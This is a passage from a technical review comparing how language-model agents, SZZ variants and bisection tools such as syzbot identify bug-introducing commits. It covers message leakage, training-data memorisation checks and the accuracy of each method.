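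|---|---|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Message only | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Diff only | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plain SZZ, for comparison | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Either the fix's message or its diff alone is nearly as good as both, and Risse and Böhme conclude that much of the information in the two overlaps. In the AMD display bug, for example, the agent searched for "fsleep". Risse and Böhme count this term as coming from the message, but it is also in the line that the fix removes. The four-point gap between message and diff is about four fixes, too few to show that the message is more useful.

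Judging by how Risse and Böhme describe SZZ-Agent, it still saw the blamed commits with their messages and diffs when it was given neither source. This may explain why its score of 0.48 seems high. If it rejected those commits, it also saw the complete files just before and just after the fix, and finally the diffs and messages of the last candidates.

Comparing the files just before and just after the fix reveals the withheld diff, so if the agent had usually reached the second stage, it should have scored close to the 0.73 it got with the diff. It probably picked one of the blamed commits in the first stage instead, without knowing what the bug was. L-SZZ and R-SZZ, which also pick one blamed commit without understanding the bug, scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the same fixes. Alternatively, Risse and Böhme may have withheld the file versions too, although they mention withholding only the message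 and the diff.

The "message only" row has the same problem, because the list of blamed commits depends on the lines the fix deleted. The agent therefore benefited from the diff without seeing it. The cleanest comparison is between the first and third rows, which differ only in the fix's message. With the message, the agent found the right commit for about eight more fixes in 100.

Kondo and colleagues removed every commit message from the 79 Java repositories and left the code and the order of the commits unchanged. They also removed the fix message from the prompt. They then ran Claude Code three times on each bug, as in their main test.

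| Average per run | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Right commits | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Wrong commits | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| F1 | 0.771 | 0.751 |
| Shell calls per bug | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Seconds per bug | 49 | 61 |
| Cost per bug | $0.166 | $0.198 |

Without commit messages, the agent lost two right answers out of 79, which is not a statistically significant difference. It made a third more shell calls, took a quarter more time and cost a fifth more, and all three increases are significant. When it had the messages, more than half of its searches began with a list of hashes and message titles. Without them, the list contains only hashes, so the agent had to open more diffs to learn what each commit had done.

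A non-significant result from 79 bugs doesn't rule out a real loss. If removing the messages only turned right answers into wrong ones, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.06 for five such changes and 0.03 for six. Kondo and colleagues used a finer test on averages over three runs, but it could still have missed a true loss of about six percentage points.

### Why the losses differ

Sample size can explain only part of the disagreement. If Claude Code had really lost 20 points without messages, it would have missed about 16 more of the 79 bugs, and chance would not reduce that to two. The gap between the eight points on kernel fixes and the two on Java fixes is much less certain, because it is only about four or five bugs.

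Freedom to search probably explains more. LLMBisect cannot make up for missing messages because it runs the same steps with poorer input. Claude Code ran more commands when the messages were gone and recovered nearly all its accuracy. This rise in shell calls is the most direct evidence for the explanation. SZZ-Agent lies between the two, since it can read files but follows a fixed order and cannot search the repository.

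Sonnet 5 is also almost two years newer than o1-preview. A stronger model may need less help from a commit message to see why a change causes a failure, which is the step where o1-preview went wrong in the GSM case. But no team ran the same method on an old and a new model, with and without messages, so the effect of the model is unknown.

Message quality may matter too. Kernel messages tend to be more detailed than those of smaller projects, so removing them takes away more information. Risse and Böhme's kernel test fits this explanation, because a strong recent model still lost eight points even though it kept the messages of all the earlier commits.

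Before their main test, Kondo and colleagues had also deleted every clue to the introducing commit from the fix messages. Removing the messages therefore took less information from their agent than from LLMBisect, whose messages kept everything except the Fixes tags. Some of the 20-point drop may come from losing such clues rather than from losing an explanation of the bug.

### Messages that contain the answer

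All 79 Java fix messages originally contained the hash of the introducing commit. This is no accident, because Rosa and colleagues built the collection by searching for such messages. Kondo and colleagues also found other clues in 32 of them, in four overlapping groups:

- 17 described the change that introduced the bug.
- 11 linked to an issue or a pull request, which in turn led to particular commits.
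- 6 identified the author of the introducing commit.
- 5 gave its date or period.

One fix in the set repairs a file of chemical data that still listed species under their old names. The original message gave the hash of the earlier commit, explained that it had renamed the species, and ended with an apology "from me for introducing" the bug. Even without the hash, an agent could have looked for an earlier commit about renaming species or gone through the same author's commits. The edited message keeps only the symptom, the repair and thanks to the person who reported the bug. One researcher edited all the messages and another reviewed the edits, and they disagreed about only one.

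Kondo and colleagues then replaced the fix commit in each repository with a copy that carried the edited message, so the agent could not find the original text with a Git command. They also recorded all traffic between Claude Code and the model, and found that every hash in an answer had already appeared in the output of a command during the agent's search.

Other studies removed less:

| Study | Removed from the fix message | What may have remained |
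|---|---|---|
| *LLMBisect* | Fixes tags | hashes and descriptions in the body |
| Risse and Böhme | hashes of the true commits, and Fixes tags that cite them | titles and descriptions of those commits |
| Lyu and colleagues (AGENTSZZ) | Fixes tags, and hashes in the titles of GitHub commits | descriptions, and the original message in the repository |
| Kondo and colleagues | hashes, descriptions, links, authors and dates | symptoms and the repair |

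Risse and Böhme replaced the hash of each bug-introducing commit with the placeholder COMMIT_HASH. However, kernel developers who mention a commit in the body of a message usually include its title, which the placeholder leaves in place. An agent with a folder of earlier commits could search for that title. The placeholder may also be a clue, because it replaces only the hashes of bug-introducing commits and so marks the sentence that describes the one the agent is looking for.

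Lyu and colleagues cleaned the text that AGENTSZZ receives at the start. But the agent also has a tool that displays any commit in the repository, and they do not mention changing the fix commit there. The tool hides routine lines such as reviewers' names, but they don't specify whether it also hides Fixes tags or hashes in ordinary sentences.

The gap in *LLMBisect* matters most, because the pipeline deliberately searches fix messages for commit hashes, and the paper describes removing only the Fixes tags. If the body of a message cited the introducing commit, the pipeline could find the hash, and the model could also read the sentence about it.

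A side result from AGENTSZZ gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Lyu and colleagues tested a version without tools, which had to answer from the fix alone. Its recall was between 0 and 0.027 on GitHub and Apache, but 0.125 on Linux, or about 195 introducing commits. Without tools, a model has to read a hash in its input or remember it from training. The simpler explanation is that the longer kernel messages had leftover hashes in them, although the kernel is also the project whose hashes a model is most likely to have memorised.

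One sentence in the paper suggests that this version could still run raw Git commands, but they should have helped at least as much in the smaller GitHub and Apache repositories, where it found almost nothing.

If roughly one kernel message in eight still cites the culprit, LLMBisect's 91% and its 20-point loss without messages are both somewhat too high. The effect is probably limited, since a model doesn't always use a hash in its input. LLMBisect with GPT-5-mini reached only 66% in the test by Qi and colleagues, although the Linux messages still contained the introducing commit's hash.

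The fuller clean-up by Kondo and colleagues may partly explain why Risse and Böhme's two agents scored lower in the Java retest than in the original test. AGENTSZZ also dropped, from 0.735 to 0.685, even though it now ran on a stronger model. LLM4SZZ, which traces lines and cannot search for a description, rose slightly, from 0.587 to 0.606. We would expect this pattern if the agents had been using clues in the messages, but each drop amounts to only three or four fixes, and the tests differ in other ways too.

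Whether a description of the culprit counts as a leak depends on the user. A developer who is writing a fix and doesn't know the origin of the bug can't describe the culprit in the message, so the cleaned messages are the fair test for this use. A company checking whether its copy of Linux contains a published vulnerability has the published message, so any clues in it are legitimate evidence.

### Vague, wrong and misleading messages

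The three experiments compare complete messages with none and don't test vague or wrong ones. The run without messages gives a rough lower limit for vague messages, because a title such as "update code" is hardly worse than no title. At that limit, Claude Code would lose little accuracy and spend about a fifth more. A wrong message could do more harm than a missing one by misdirecting the search.

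Some of LLMBisect's errors involved vague fix messages. In two of the ten cases where none of its lists included the introducing commit, that commit had changed the same file as the fix but different functions or variables, and the fix message did not contain the names that would have connected them. The test set may understate this problem. *LLMBisect* acknowledges that developers who add a Fixes tag may also write more detailed messages, and there is no collection of kernel bugs without tags to check this against.

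In the Java audit, seven of the 79 developers named the wrong commit in their fix's commit message. An agent that could read the hash would have repeated the mistake and been marked correct. Removing the hashes prevents this, but the labels are still wrong.

An accurate message can also mislead, because it describes the whole commit, which may contain several unrelated edits. Developers often fix a bug, rename a variable and tidy up a file in the same commit, which researchers call a tangled change. When a bug fix is tangled, SZZ also traces the lines that have nothing to do with the bug, and can identify the wrong commit. Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025), in *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, cite an earlier estimate that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in bug-fixing commits contribute to the fix. They tested whether a language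 model can tell edits that belong to the fix from those that don't, and how much the message helps.

The model is given the diff of one Java method, with or without the commit message, and classifies the edit as part of a bug fix or not. The test set has 1,764 edits. Of these, 730 come from bug-fixing commits that changed only one method, and 727 come from methods that had never been part of a bug fix. The other 307 come from bug-fixing commits that changed several methods. Opu and colleagues labelled these by hand and found that 166 were part of the fix and 141 were not. The table gives F1 scores for identifying bug-fix edits.

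| Model | Diff only | Diff and message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.877 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.738 | 0.831 |

The diff alone is of little use for identifying bug fixes. About half of the edits are bug fixes, so a rule that always answers "bug fix" would have an F1 of 0.67. Adding the commit message raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.654 to 0.868 and its recall from 0.831 to 0.886. With the message, Gemini found 99% of the bug fixes, but only 72% of the edits it labeled as bug fixes actually were bug fixes.

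These gains probably overstate the value of messages for untangling. Opu and colleagues note that researchers usually identify bug-fixing commits by their messages. If their source dataset was built this way, the word "fix" in a message almost gives away the label for the 1,457 edits they labelled automatically. This would be a milder form of the leak in the bug-tracing tests. Only the 307 hand-labelled edits really test untangling, because the message describes a fix and the edit may or may not belong to it. The published scores combine these edits with the rest.

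According to its message, one commit to PMD, a tool that checks Java code, fixes false alarms about static fields and corrects a version number. In one of the methods it changes, the only edit renames a variable from "occurance" to "occ". GPT-4o called this edit a bug fix, both with plain instructions and with two worked examples in the prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model compared the message with the diff, found that the rename could not affect the false alarms, and answered correctly.

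The overall scores don't support Opu and colleagues' view that this case shows a strength of step-by-step reasoning. Without examples, switching from plain instructions to step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.877 to 0.846 and its precision from 0.868 to 0.770, so it mistook more harmless edits for bug fixes. Adding the two examples to the step-by-step prompt raised F1 to 0.883, barely above the plain prompt's score.

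## Whether the model had seen the repository in training

Even with clean commit messages, a model might name the right commit from its training data without tracing the bug. The Linux kernel, the GitHub projects and the Apache projects are public, and so are the labelled datasets that researchers built from them.

A model may have seen four relevant things in training. In the AMD display bug, they are the driver's code, the introducing commit that added the call to fsleep(), the fix that replaced the call, and the label, which is the Fixes tag linking the two commits. Only the label gives the answer directly. Knowing the code helps a model understand the bug, as it would help an experienced developer, and knowing the introducing commit may help it recognise the right entry in a long list. Knowing the fix adds less because these tests give the model the fix anyway, although it may also have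 read the bug report or the review discussion in training.

The table shows which of the four a model could have seen in each test.

| Test | Model | Code | Introducing commit | Fix | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondo and colleagues, 79 Java fixes | Claude Sonnet 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AGENTSZZ, Linux, GitHub and Apache fixes | GPT-5-mini | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tang and colleagues, later fixes | GPT-4o-mini | yes | often | no | no |
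| Risse and Böhme, 100 recent kernel fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | often | no | no |
| *LLMBisect*, 100 vulnerabilities numbered 2024 | o1-preview | yes | often | probably not | probably not |

The last three tests use a date split, which compares accuracy on fixes from before and after the model's training cutoff. Lyu and colleagues did not run this test for AGENTSZZ, reasoning that earlier work had found no material effect of leakage in similar settings. But the obvious example of that work, the test by Tang and colleagues, used GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end earlier than GPT-5-mini's.

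### Fixes made after the training cutoff

A model that remembers labels should do worse on fixes made after its cutoff. Three teams looked for such a drop.

GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ends in October 2023, so Tang and colleagues extended two of their three collections with fixes made after that date. For the kernel set, they sampled 500 of 9,913 tagged fixes. For the GitHub set, they searched the same projects for new commits whose messages named the commit that introduced the bug. They found 186 candidates, of which 148 passed a manual check. They did not extend the Apache set because labeling it would have required too much manual work.

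Risse and Böhme sampled 100 of the 5,275 kernel fixes they collected, all published between September 2025 and January 2026, after the August 2025 cutoff that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.5. *LLMBisect* compares two sets of 100 kernel vulnerabilities, one with 2023 catalogue numbers and the other with 2024 numbers.

| Method | Earlier bugs | Later bugs | Change | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
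| SZZ-Agent, Linux | 0.77 (200) | 0.81 (100) | +0.04 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent, Linux | 0.81 (200) | 0.82 (100) | +0.01 | −0.08 to +0.10 |
| LLMBisect, Linux | 0.92 (100) | 0.90 (100) | −0.02 | −0.10 to +0.06 |
| LLM4SZZ, Linux | 0.588 (1,500) | 0.609 (500) | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.07 |
| LLM4SZZ, GitHub | 0.647 (361) | 0.624 (148) | −0.02 | −0.12 to +0.07 |

The LLMBisect scores are the share of bugs it got right, and the others are F1 scores. The numbers in parentheses are the bugs in each sample. None of the papers gives an interval for the change, so these are approximate calculations that treat every score as a share of bugs solved. For SZZ-Agent, the standard error of the difference is

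√(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 200 + 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049,

and 1.96 times that is about 0.10 on either side of the observed gain of 0.04. F1 is not exactly a share of bugs, but it is close to one when a method usually names one commit and each bug has one true commit.

Three scores rose after the cutoff and two fell, all by small amounts, so a large effect from memorised labels is unlikely. If half of SZZ-Agent's right answers on the older fixes had come from remembered labels, its score would probably have dropped far below 0.77. A modest effect is still possible, because the lower ends of the intervals are drops of 3 points in the largest test and 6 to 12 points in the others.

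### Were the newer kernel bugs easier?

A date split is also a fair test only if the two groups of bugs are equally hard. SZZ isn't trained, so its scores help show whether they are. Plain SZZ scored 0.54 on the older kernel fixes and 0.56 on the newer ones. Risse and Böhme also ran six rule-based variants, of which five rose by four to seven points and one, V-SZZ, fell by two. The seven methods gained between three and four points on average.

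So the newer sample was probably a little easier, and SZZ-Agent's gain of four points is about what a method with no memory of the labels would gain. Subtracting plain SZZ's gain leaves +0.02, with an interval of about −0.13 to +0.17 if the two methods' errors were independent. Their errors are probably correlated because both methods worked on the same fixes, so the interval should be somewhat narrower, but this check cannot exclude a modest effect of memorization either.

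LLM4SZZ's score instead fell in the same test, from 0.64 to 0.62. The drop is probably noise rather than a sign that GPT-4o-mini had benefited from exposure to the older fixes, because Tang and colleagues found a two-point rise on much larger kernel samples.

Risse and Böhme write that their result "rules out data leakage as an explanation for SZZ-Agent's effectiveness". This is right about most of the agent's advantage, because it beat LLM4SZZ by 19 points and plain SZZ by 25 on the recent fixes, whose labels did not exist when the model was trained. The claim is too strong for the older scores, since a few points of the 0.77 could still come from memory. They also made no date split for the GitHub and Apache collections, where the agent's scores come entirely from fixes made before the cutoff.

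The model could have seen even some of the recent fixes in training, because kernel developers post patches on public mailing lists before maintainers merge them. The posted version often already has its Fixes tag. A fix that entered the kernel in early September 2025 may have been public in August. This could affect only a few of the 100 cases.

Detecting a small effect would take much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 0.80 to 0.75, a team would need about 1,100 fixes on each side of the cutoff. Risse and Böhme had already collected enough recent fixes. Simple-SZZ-Agent cost $0.38 per bug, so running it on 1,100 of those fixes would have cost about $420.

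### Does a 2024 number mean a 2024 fix?

*LLMBisect* states that the 2024 vulnerabilities were published after the model's knowledge cutoff, and that similar accuracy on both years rules out the possibility that prior knowledge influenced the results. But the relevant date is when the fix commit became public, because the label comes from the Fixes tag in that commit. If a developer fixed a bug in 2022 and the bug received a catalogue number in 2024, the tag had already been public for two years.

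According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's own team assigns CVE numbers automatically only after a fix has reached a stable version of the kernel, and it tracks each number by the hash of the original fix. The rule doesn't limit how long after the fix a number can be assigned, so such delays are possible.

In practice, the year in the number does seem to follow the age of the fix. A May 2024 message on oss-sec, a mailing list about security flaws in open-source software, gives counts from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Of the 977 numbers the kernel team had assigned since it started doing so earlier that year, 435 began with 2024, 180 with 2023 and 304 with 2021. Kroah-Hartman explained that the numbers older than 2023 came from working through an older database of past flaws.

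Most of the 2024 sample therefore probably consists of fixes from 2024 or late 2023, after the model's cutoff. This is an inference from the team's usual practice, as *LLMBisect* gives no dates for the fixes in the 100 sampled cases. The split by year therefore only roughly separates fixes the model could have seen in training from those it couldn't. The 2023 group may also include late fixes that the model never saw, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of any effect.

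The two groups also differ in the kinds of bugs they contain. *LLMBisect* notes that the criteria became looser in 2024, so many bugs without security relevance also received numbers. These bugs could mask a loss of accuracy from missing labels if they are easier to trace, or account for the two extra errors if they are harder. V-SZZ's accuracy for each year would help to separate the effect of bug difficulty from that of missing labels, as plain SZZ's did for the recent kernel fixes, but the paper reports only V-SZZ's total.

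### Answers from an agent without tools

The version of AGENTSZZ without tools, which had to answer from the fix alone, provides a different kind of evidence.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.748 |
| GitHub, C | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.815 |
| GitHub, Java | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.735 |
| Apache | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.556 |

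On Linux, these scores correspond to about 195 right answers out of roughly 920. The model gave about two right answers out of roughly 220 on the GitHub C projects, and two out of about 70 on the Java projects. It usually answered even when it had no basis for an answer.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the tools are indispensable, but they do not discuss why Linux differs from the other sets. Two explanations are plausible, because a model can get a correct hash only from its memory or its input. Both are inferences from the numbers.

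The first explanation is that the model has memorised kernel hashes. Kernel commits have many public copies in mirrors, mailing-list archives and the separately maintained stable versions, and each copy of a fix message repeats its Fixes tag. A message in a small GitHub project may exist in only one place. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so if this explanation is right, the model should score higher on Linux.

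The second explanation is that hashes remained in the body of the kernel messages. The GitHub scores support this. Every GitHub message originally named the culprit, so the near-zero scores show that the cleaning removed the hashes there. The cleaning of the Linux messages was narrower, and the score on them was higher.

The second explanation seems more likely, because copying a hash from the input is much easier than recalling one from more than a million kernel commits, though both could be true. Searching the 1,500 cleaned messages for the hashes of the labelled commits would mostly answer the question, as would running the version without tools on fixes made after the model's cutoff, but the paper reports neither check.

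Either way, the effect on the full agent's score is probably small. With tools, AGENTSZZ found about 1,110 of the 1,562 introducing commits on Linux. If these include all 195 that the model could name without tools, it found 915 of the other 1,367, or 67%. If it had found the 195 at the same rate, without a remembered or leftover hash, it would have found about 65 fewer commits, and its recall would have dropped from 0.71 to 0.67. With the same model, its F1 on Linux was more than 15 points higher than LLM4SZZ's, so most of that lead would remain.

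### Hashes that appeared during the search

The Java test by Kondo and colleagues has the highest risk of memorised labels. Its fixes date from 2020 or earlier, the original messages with their hashes are still on GitHub, and the answer key has been public for years. All of this could have been in Claude Sonnet 5's training data, and cleaning the messages in the test repositories can't remove it from there.

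In the recorded traffic, every hash in an answer had already appeared in a command's output. This rules out only that the model recited a hash from memory alone. Almost every run began with git log, which can print hundreds of hashes, including the right one. A model that remembered that the culprit was "the commit that renamed the species" could pick it from the list and pass the check. Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the use of bug information learned in training.

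Two of their other results bear on this question, although they did not collect them for this purpose. The first comes from the run without commit messages. Git calculates a commit's hash from its content, its message and the hashes of the commits before it, so deleting the messages changes the hashes throughout the repository. Claude Code could not have used remembered hashes or titles to find the commit in that run, yet its accuracy hardly fell. Remembering what the code change looked like could still have helped.

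The second piece of evidence is the audit of the labels. If the model had remembered the developers' messages, it should have repeated their mistakes. On the four bugs with corrected labels, Claude Code nearly always named the corrected commit instead. The audit may have missed wrong labels that the agent repeated, but when the agent named a corrected commit, it was not repeating the developers' messages.

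Separate runs reached the same answer by different routes, which also suggests that the model was not recalling it. Some runs opened a wrong commit first, which a model that remembered the answer would have little reason to do. However, the model may remember some bugs and not others.

### Familiar code

None of these tests rules out that the model knew the project from training. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that many of the commits that introduced the bugs in their set of recent fixes may be in the training data. They argue that this is not leakage, because nothing marked those commits as faulty until the fix and its tag appeared.

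The argument holds for kernel developers, because the next kernel bug they trace will also be in code that the model has probably seen. It doesn't hold for a company with private code, and Risse and Böhme leave open how well their agents would work on projects that are entirely absent from the training data. A model trained on the kernel has learned what its locking functions do and which drivers share a library, but it has to learn a private program's conventions from the files it opens.

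Some bugs in the paper's sample that were fixed between September 2025 and January 2026 must also have been introduced after the model's cutoff. A separate score for these bugs would help show whether accuracy depends on the model having seen the introducing commit, but the paper doesn't report one.

Current models have probably seen any popular public project. *BenchChecker* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether a model trained on a benchmark, and it considers exposure to the repository separately from exposure to the individual patch. It covers two benchmarks of real bug fixes, SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. For every closed-source model it analysed, it found statistical evidence (p < 0.05) that the benchmark repositories were in the training data. These repositories are popular open-source libraries, and the kernel is at least as well known. The many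 small Java repositories in the Rosa collection may be less familiar. No team has published a similar analysis for the bug-tracing collections.

### What happens when the code changes

Researchers can remove familiarity by using code that no model has seen or by rewriting known code so that it looks different but works the same. None of the bug-tracing studies has done either with a language model. The closest evidence comes from program repair, where a model writes the fix, and from bug localisation, where it finds the faulty file, function or line in the current version of the code.

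Much of the concern about memorisation began with Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of Java bugs whose fixes are public. One test for memorisation measures the negative log-likelihood of a text, which is low when the model gives each next word a high probability. A very low value suggests that the model has seen the text before, although simple or conventional code also scores low.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) combines this probe with rewriting the programs in ways that preserve their behaviour, such as renaming variables or adding nested conditions, and asking models to repair the bugs again. The models repaired fewer bugs after the rewriting, and the drop was larger on Defects4J than on GitBug-Java, a newer collection. Renaming particularly reduced Claude 3.7's performance, which the paper attributes to names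 acting as cues for remembered solutions.

Renaming also removes information that a person would use, since a variable called "size" is easier to understand than one called "v3", so some of the loss would occur even if the model did not remember the bug. The difference between the two collections is better evidence of memorisation, because removing meaningful names should hurt performance about equally in both.

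The drop is not always large. In *CausalRepair*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a repair system that gives DeepSeek-V3 only the statements that affected a failing test. It fixed 313 bugs in Defects4J and 289 in Defects4J-Trans, a rewritten version, which is about 8% fewer if the two sets contain the same bugs. The best competing system on the original set fixed 236. The best on the rewritten set fixed about 200, based on the published percentages, or about 15% fewer. Better evidence about the bug may make a system depend less on memory, but two pairs of totals aren't enough to establish that.

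*RustMizan* (2026), a study of security flaws in Rust programs, tests the rewriting method by deliberately contaminating three models. After ten rounds of training on the original test examples, the models were tested on both the originals and rewritten versions. Their scores for detecting flaws rose on the originals, as expected. On the rewritten code, the artificial gain in finding the faulty lines shrank, but the contaminated Qwen models still detected flaws with high accuracy. Rewriting can thus reduce the benefit of memory without eliminating it, so a good score on rewritten code doesn't prove that a model never saw the original.

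Most studies of localisation acknowledge the problem. *LocAgent* (2025) warns that SWE-bench may overlap with modern models' training data, and introduces a benchmark, Loc-Bench, partly for that reason. *Reformulate, Retrieve, Localize* (2025), which uses agents to find the files that a bug report concerns, says that its gains could come from memorisation and that readers should treat them as an upper bound on real performance.

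These results probably overstate the danger of memorization for bug tracing. A remembered patch is a complete answer in program repair, but the answer in bug tracing is a commit hash, which is hard to remember, and the agent has the fix and the history in front of it. Simple-SZZ-Agent's searches for rare shared strings would work equally well in a private repository. Familiarity with the repository should matter more for the bugs on which the agents are already weakest, where the fix and the commit that introduced the bug share no text and the agent has to know how distant parts of the program are connected.

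Neither Kondo and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues answer the question for private code. Risse and Böhme suggest training the model on a project's commit history before using it on that project, so that it can learn the project's coding patterns and conventions, but they have not tested this.

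## Finding the commit before a fix exists

The pipelines and agents that trace bugs most accurately all start from a fix, which shows them the code that was wrong. In the AMD display bug, the fix gave the agent its search term, "fsleep". Before the fix, a developer would have had only a symptom, probably a kernel warning and a list of the functions that were running. Without a fix's changed files to narrow the search, every earlier commit is a candidate. Risse and Böhme leave open whether agents can find the introducing commit from a crash report, a failing test or an alert from monitoring software.

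Knowing which commit introduced a bug would be more useful before the fix exists than after. An, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories*, cite a finding that the developer who introduced a bug eventually fixes it in 78% of cases, so the commit often shows whom to ask. The commit can also help a model write the fix. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of repairing regressions (failures in something that used to work), language models identified the root cause more effectively when they knew the introducing commit. For one bug, adding only a vague commit message about refactoring to the failing test was enough to produce a correct patch.

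### Bisection by running tests

Developers who can reproduce a failure can already find the commit that introduced it with git bisect, which needs neither a fix nor a language model. They give it an old commit where a test passes and a recent one where it fails, and it runs a binary search between them. Each test halves the range, so searching a history of 200,000 commits takes about 18 tests.

Bisection works only if the program still builds at the commits it picks, the test gives the right verdict every time, and the failure never went away once it had appeared. One wrong verdict sends the search to the wrong commit. If each verdict independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting 18 right in a row would be only 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.40.

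The best record of bisection in practice comes from syzbot, Google's service for finding bugs in the Linux kernel. It feeds the kernel random inputs until something breaks, a method called fuzzing. After a crash, it tries to produce a small program that triggers the crash again. Since 2019 it has also looked for the introducing commit by running that program on older and older releases until the crash disappears, then bisecting between the last two releases it tested.

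The first count covered 118 bisections and appeared in *syzbot* (2019), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared syzbot's answers with the developers' Fixes tags for 1,070 bugs. *Meerkat* (Bursey, Sendner and colleagues, 2026) tested syzbot's method and an improved one on 150 bugs.

| Source | Bugs | Tool | Found the right commit |
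|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Plumbers Conference, 2019 | 118 | syzbot | about 50% |
| Gu and colleagues | 1,070 | syzbot | about 33% |
| Bursey and colleagues | 150 | syzbot | 35% |
| Bursey and colleagues | 150 | Meerkat | 58% |

These shares leave out the bugs that syzbot could not bisect. By March 2023 it had disclosed 5,452 valid kernel bugs and bisected 2,305 of them. If a third of those bisections were right, it had found the introducing commit for about 14% of the bugs.

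Gu and colleagues trace more than 80% of the failures to two causes. Some test programs trigger the crash only some of the time, and syzbot often mistakes one crash for another. Bursey and colleagues describe a bug in the nilfs file system where the second problem made the search fail. The test program crashed several releases in the expected way, but on Linux 5.17 it set off an unrelated crash. Syzbot counted this as the same bug and followed unrelated crashes back to Linux 4.19, the oldest release it tests.

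The test program can also fail to trigger the bug because the surrounding code has changed. One bug in the kernel's Bluetooth code appears only when a particular request for memory fails, so the program makes the 20th request fail. Older kernels made one more request before that point, so the program needed to make the 21st fail. It still made the 20th fail, and nothing crashed. Syzbot therefore identified the commit that removed the extra request as the cause, although that commit had nothing to do with the bug.

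Meerkat checks that each crash has the same type and location as the original. It also uses all of syzbot's test programs for the bug and adapts them to older kernels. This adaptation produced most of the gain from 35% to 58%. Bursey and colleagues think bisection by execution is now close to its practical limit, partly because the kernel's built-in checks, which turn silent errors into visible crashes, change between versions.

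These checks also affect the labels. Bursey and colleagues corrected the developers' answer for 13 bugs, often because the commit they named had only added the check that exposed the fault or the feature containing the fault. This resembles the confusion between a latent fault and its trigger in the Java audit.

Even so, developers want these answers. The syzbot team wrote in *syzbot bisection analysis*, a mailing-list message about the first 118 results, that bisection had probably been the most requested feature. According to figures for 2025 from the Linux Plumbers Conference, developers dealt with 42% of syzbot's reports within 50 days when it had bisected the cause and 24% when it had not. Some of this difference is probably because bugs that syzbot can reproduce are easier both to bisect and to fix.

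On recent kernel fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent reached F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.86 by reading code, well above the accuracy of either bisection tool. However, the tools were tested on different bugs, since syzbot finds only those that a fuzzer can trigger, and the agent had the fix. For the kernel, the more accurate method needs the fix, so it can be used only after the main use for its answer has passed.

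### Ranking commits against a bug report or a failing test

If no test exists, or each run takes hours, a program can instead rank the commits by how well they match the evidence. Locus (2016) compares the words in a bug report with the words in each code change. Orca (2018) starts from a symptom, such as an error message or a customer's complaint. It scores the files against that symptom and gives each commit the score of its best-matching file. *Fast Changeset-based Bug Localization with BERT* (2021) replaced word matching with BERT, an early language model, to find commits that describe the same thing in other words. *Pre-training Code Representation with Semantic Flow Graph for Effective Bug Localization* (2023) trains a similar model on a bug report, the commit that introduced the bug and a commit that did not, so that the model learns to score the first commit higher.

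These techniques use only text. *Fonte* (An, Hong and colleagues, 2022) also uses a failing test, but doesn't run it on any older version. It records which lines the test executes in the current program and keeps only the commits that changed the methods containing those lines. It then drops the commits that changed only formatting and scores the rest in two steps.

First it rates each line by the Ochiai formula:

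failing tests that run the line ÷ √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line)

With one failing test, a line that only that test runs scores 1. A line that three passing tests also run scores 1 ÷ √4, or 0.5, because it evidently works in other situations. Each line's score is then used to rank it, and its vote goes to the commits in the history of its method. In the best configuration, the top-ranked line's vote counts as 1 and the fourth-ranked line's as a quarter. Each vote shrinks by 10% for every newer commit to the same code, because an old mistake would probably have been found already.

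An and colleagues later compared Fonte with other methods, including Bug2Commit and FBL-BERT, on 206 Java bugs from Defects4J. Bug2Commit, a method for large systems, matches bug reports with commit messages and file names. FBL-BERT is the 2021 method that uses BERT. Every method ranked the same shortened list of commits, which held about 11% of the history on average.

| Method | Evidence | Introducing commit ranked first | In the top five |
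|---|---|---|---|
| Fonte | tests | 32.0% | 68.9% |
| Fonte | bug report | 30.6% | 62.6% |
| Bug2Commit | bug report and error messages | 17.0% | 57.3% |
| FBL-BERT | bug report | 14.1% | 38.3% |
| Random order | none | 1.5% | 32.5% |

The figure for random order shows that many of the lists were short. This is because An and colleagues labelled 63 of the 2022 paper's 130 bugs themselves and, to save labour, picked only bugs with at most ten candidates for these. The other 67 came from the collection by Wen and colleagues.

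| Fonte in 2022 | 67 bugs from the earlier collection | 63 bugs with short lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 9 (13%) | 38 (60%) |
| In the top five | 38 (57%) | 60 (95%) |
| In the top five by random order | 6 (9%) | 59 (94%) |

The top-five score is almost meaningless on the short lists. The 76 bugs that An and colleagues added later seem harder. If Fonte's answers on the first 130 did not change, it ranked the right commit first for about 20% of all bugs outside the short-list group and in the top five for about 57%. These are probably fairer estimates than 32% and 69%.

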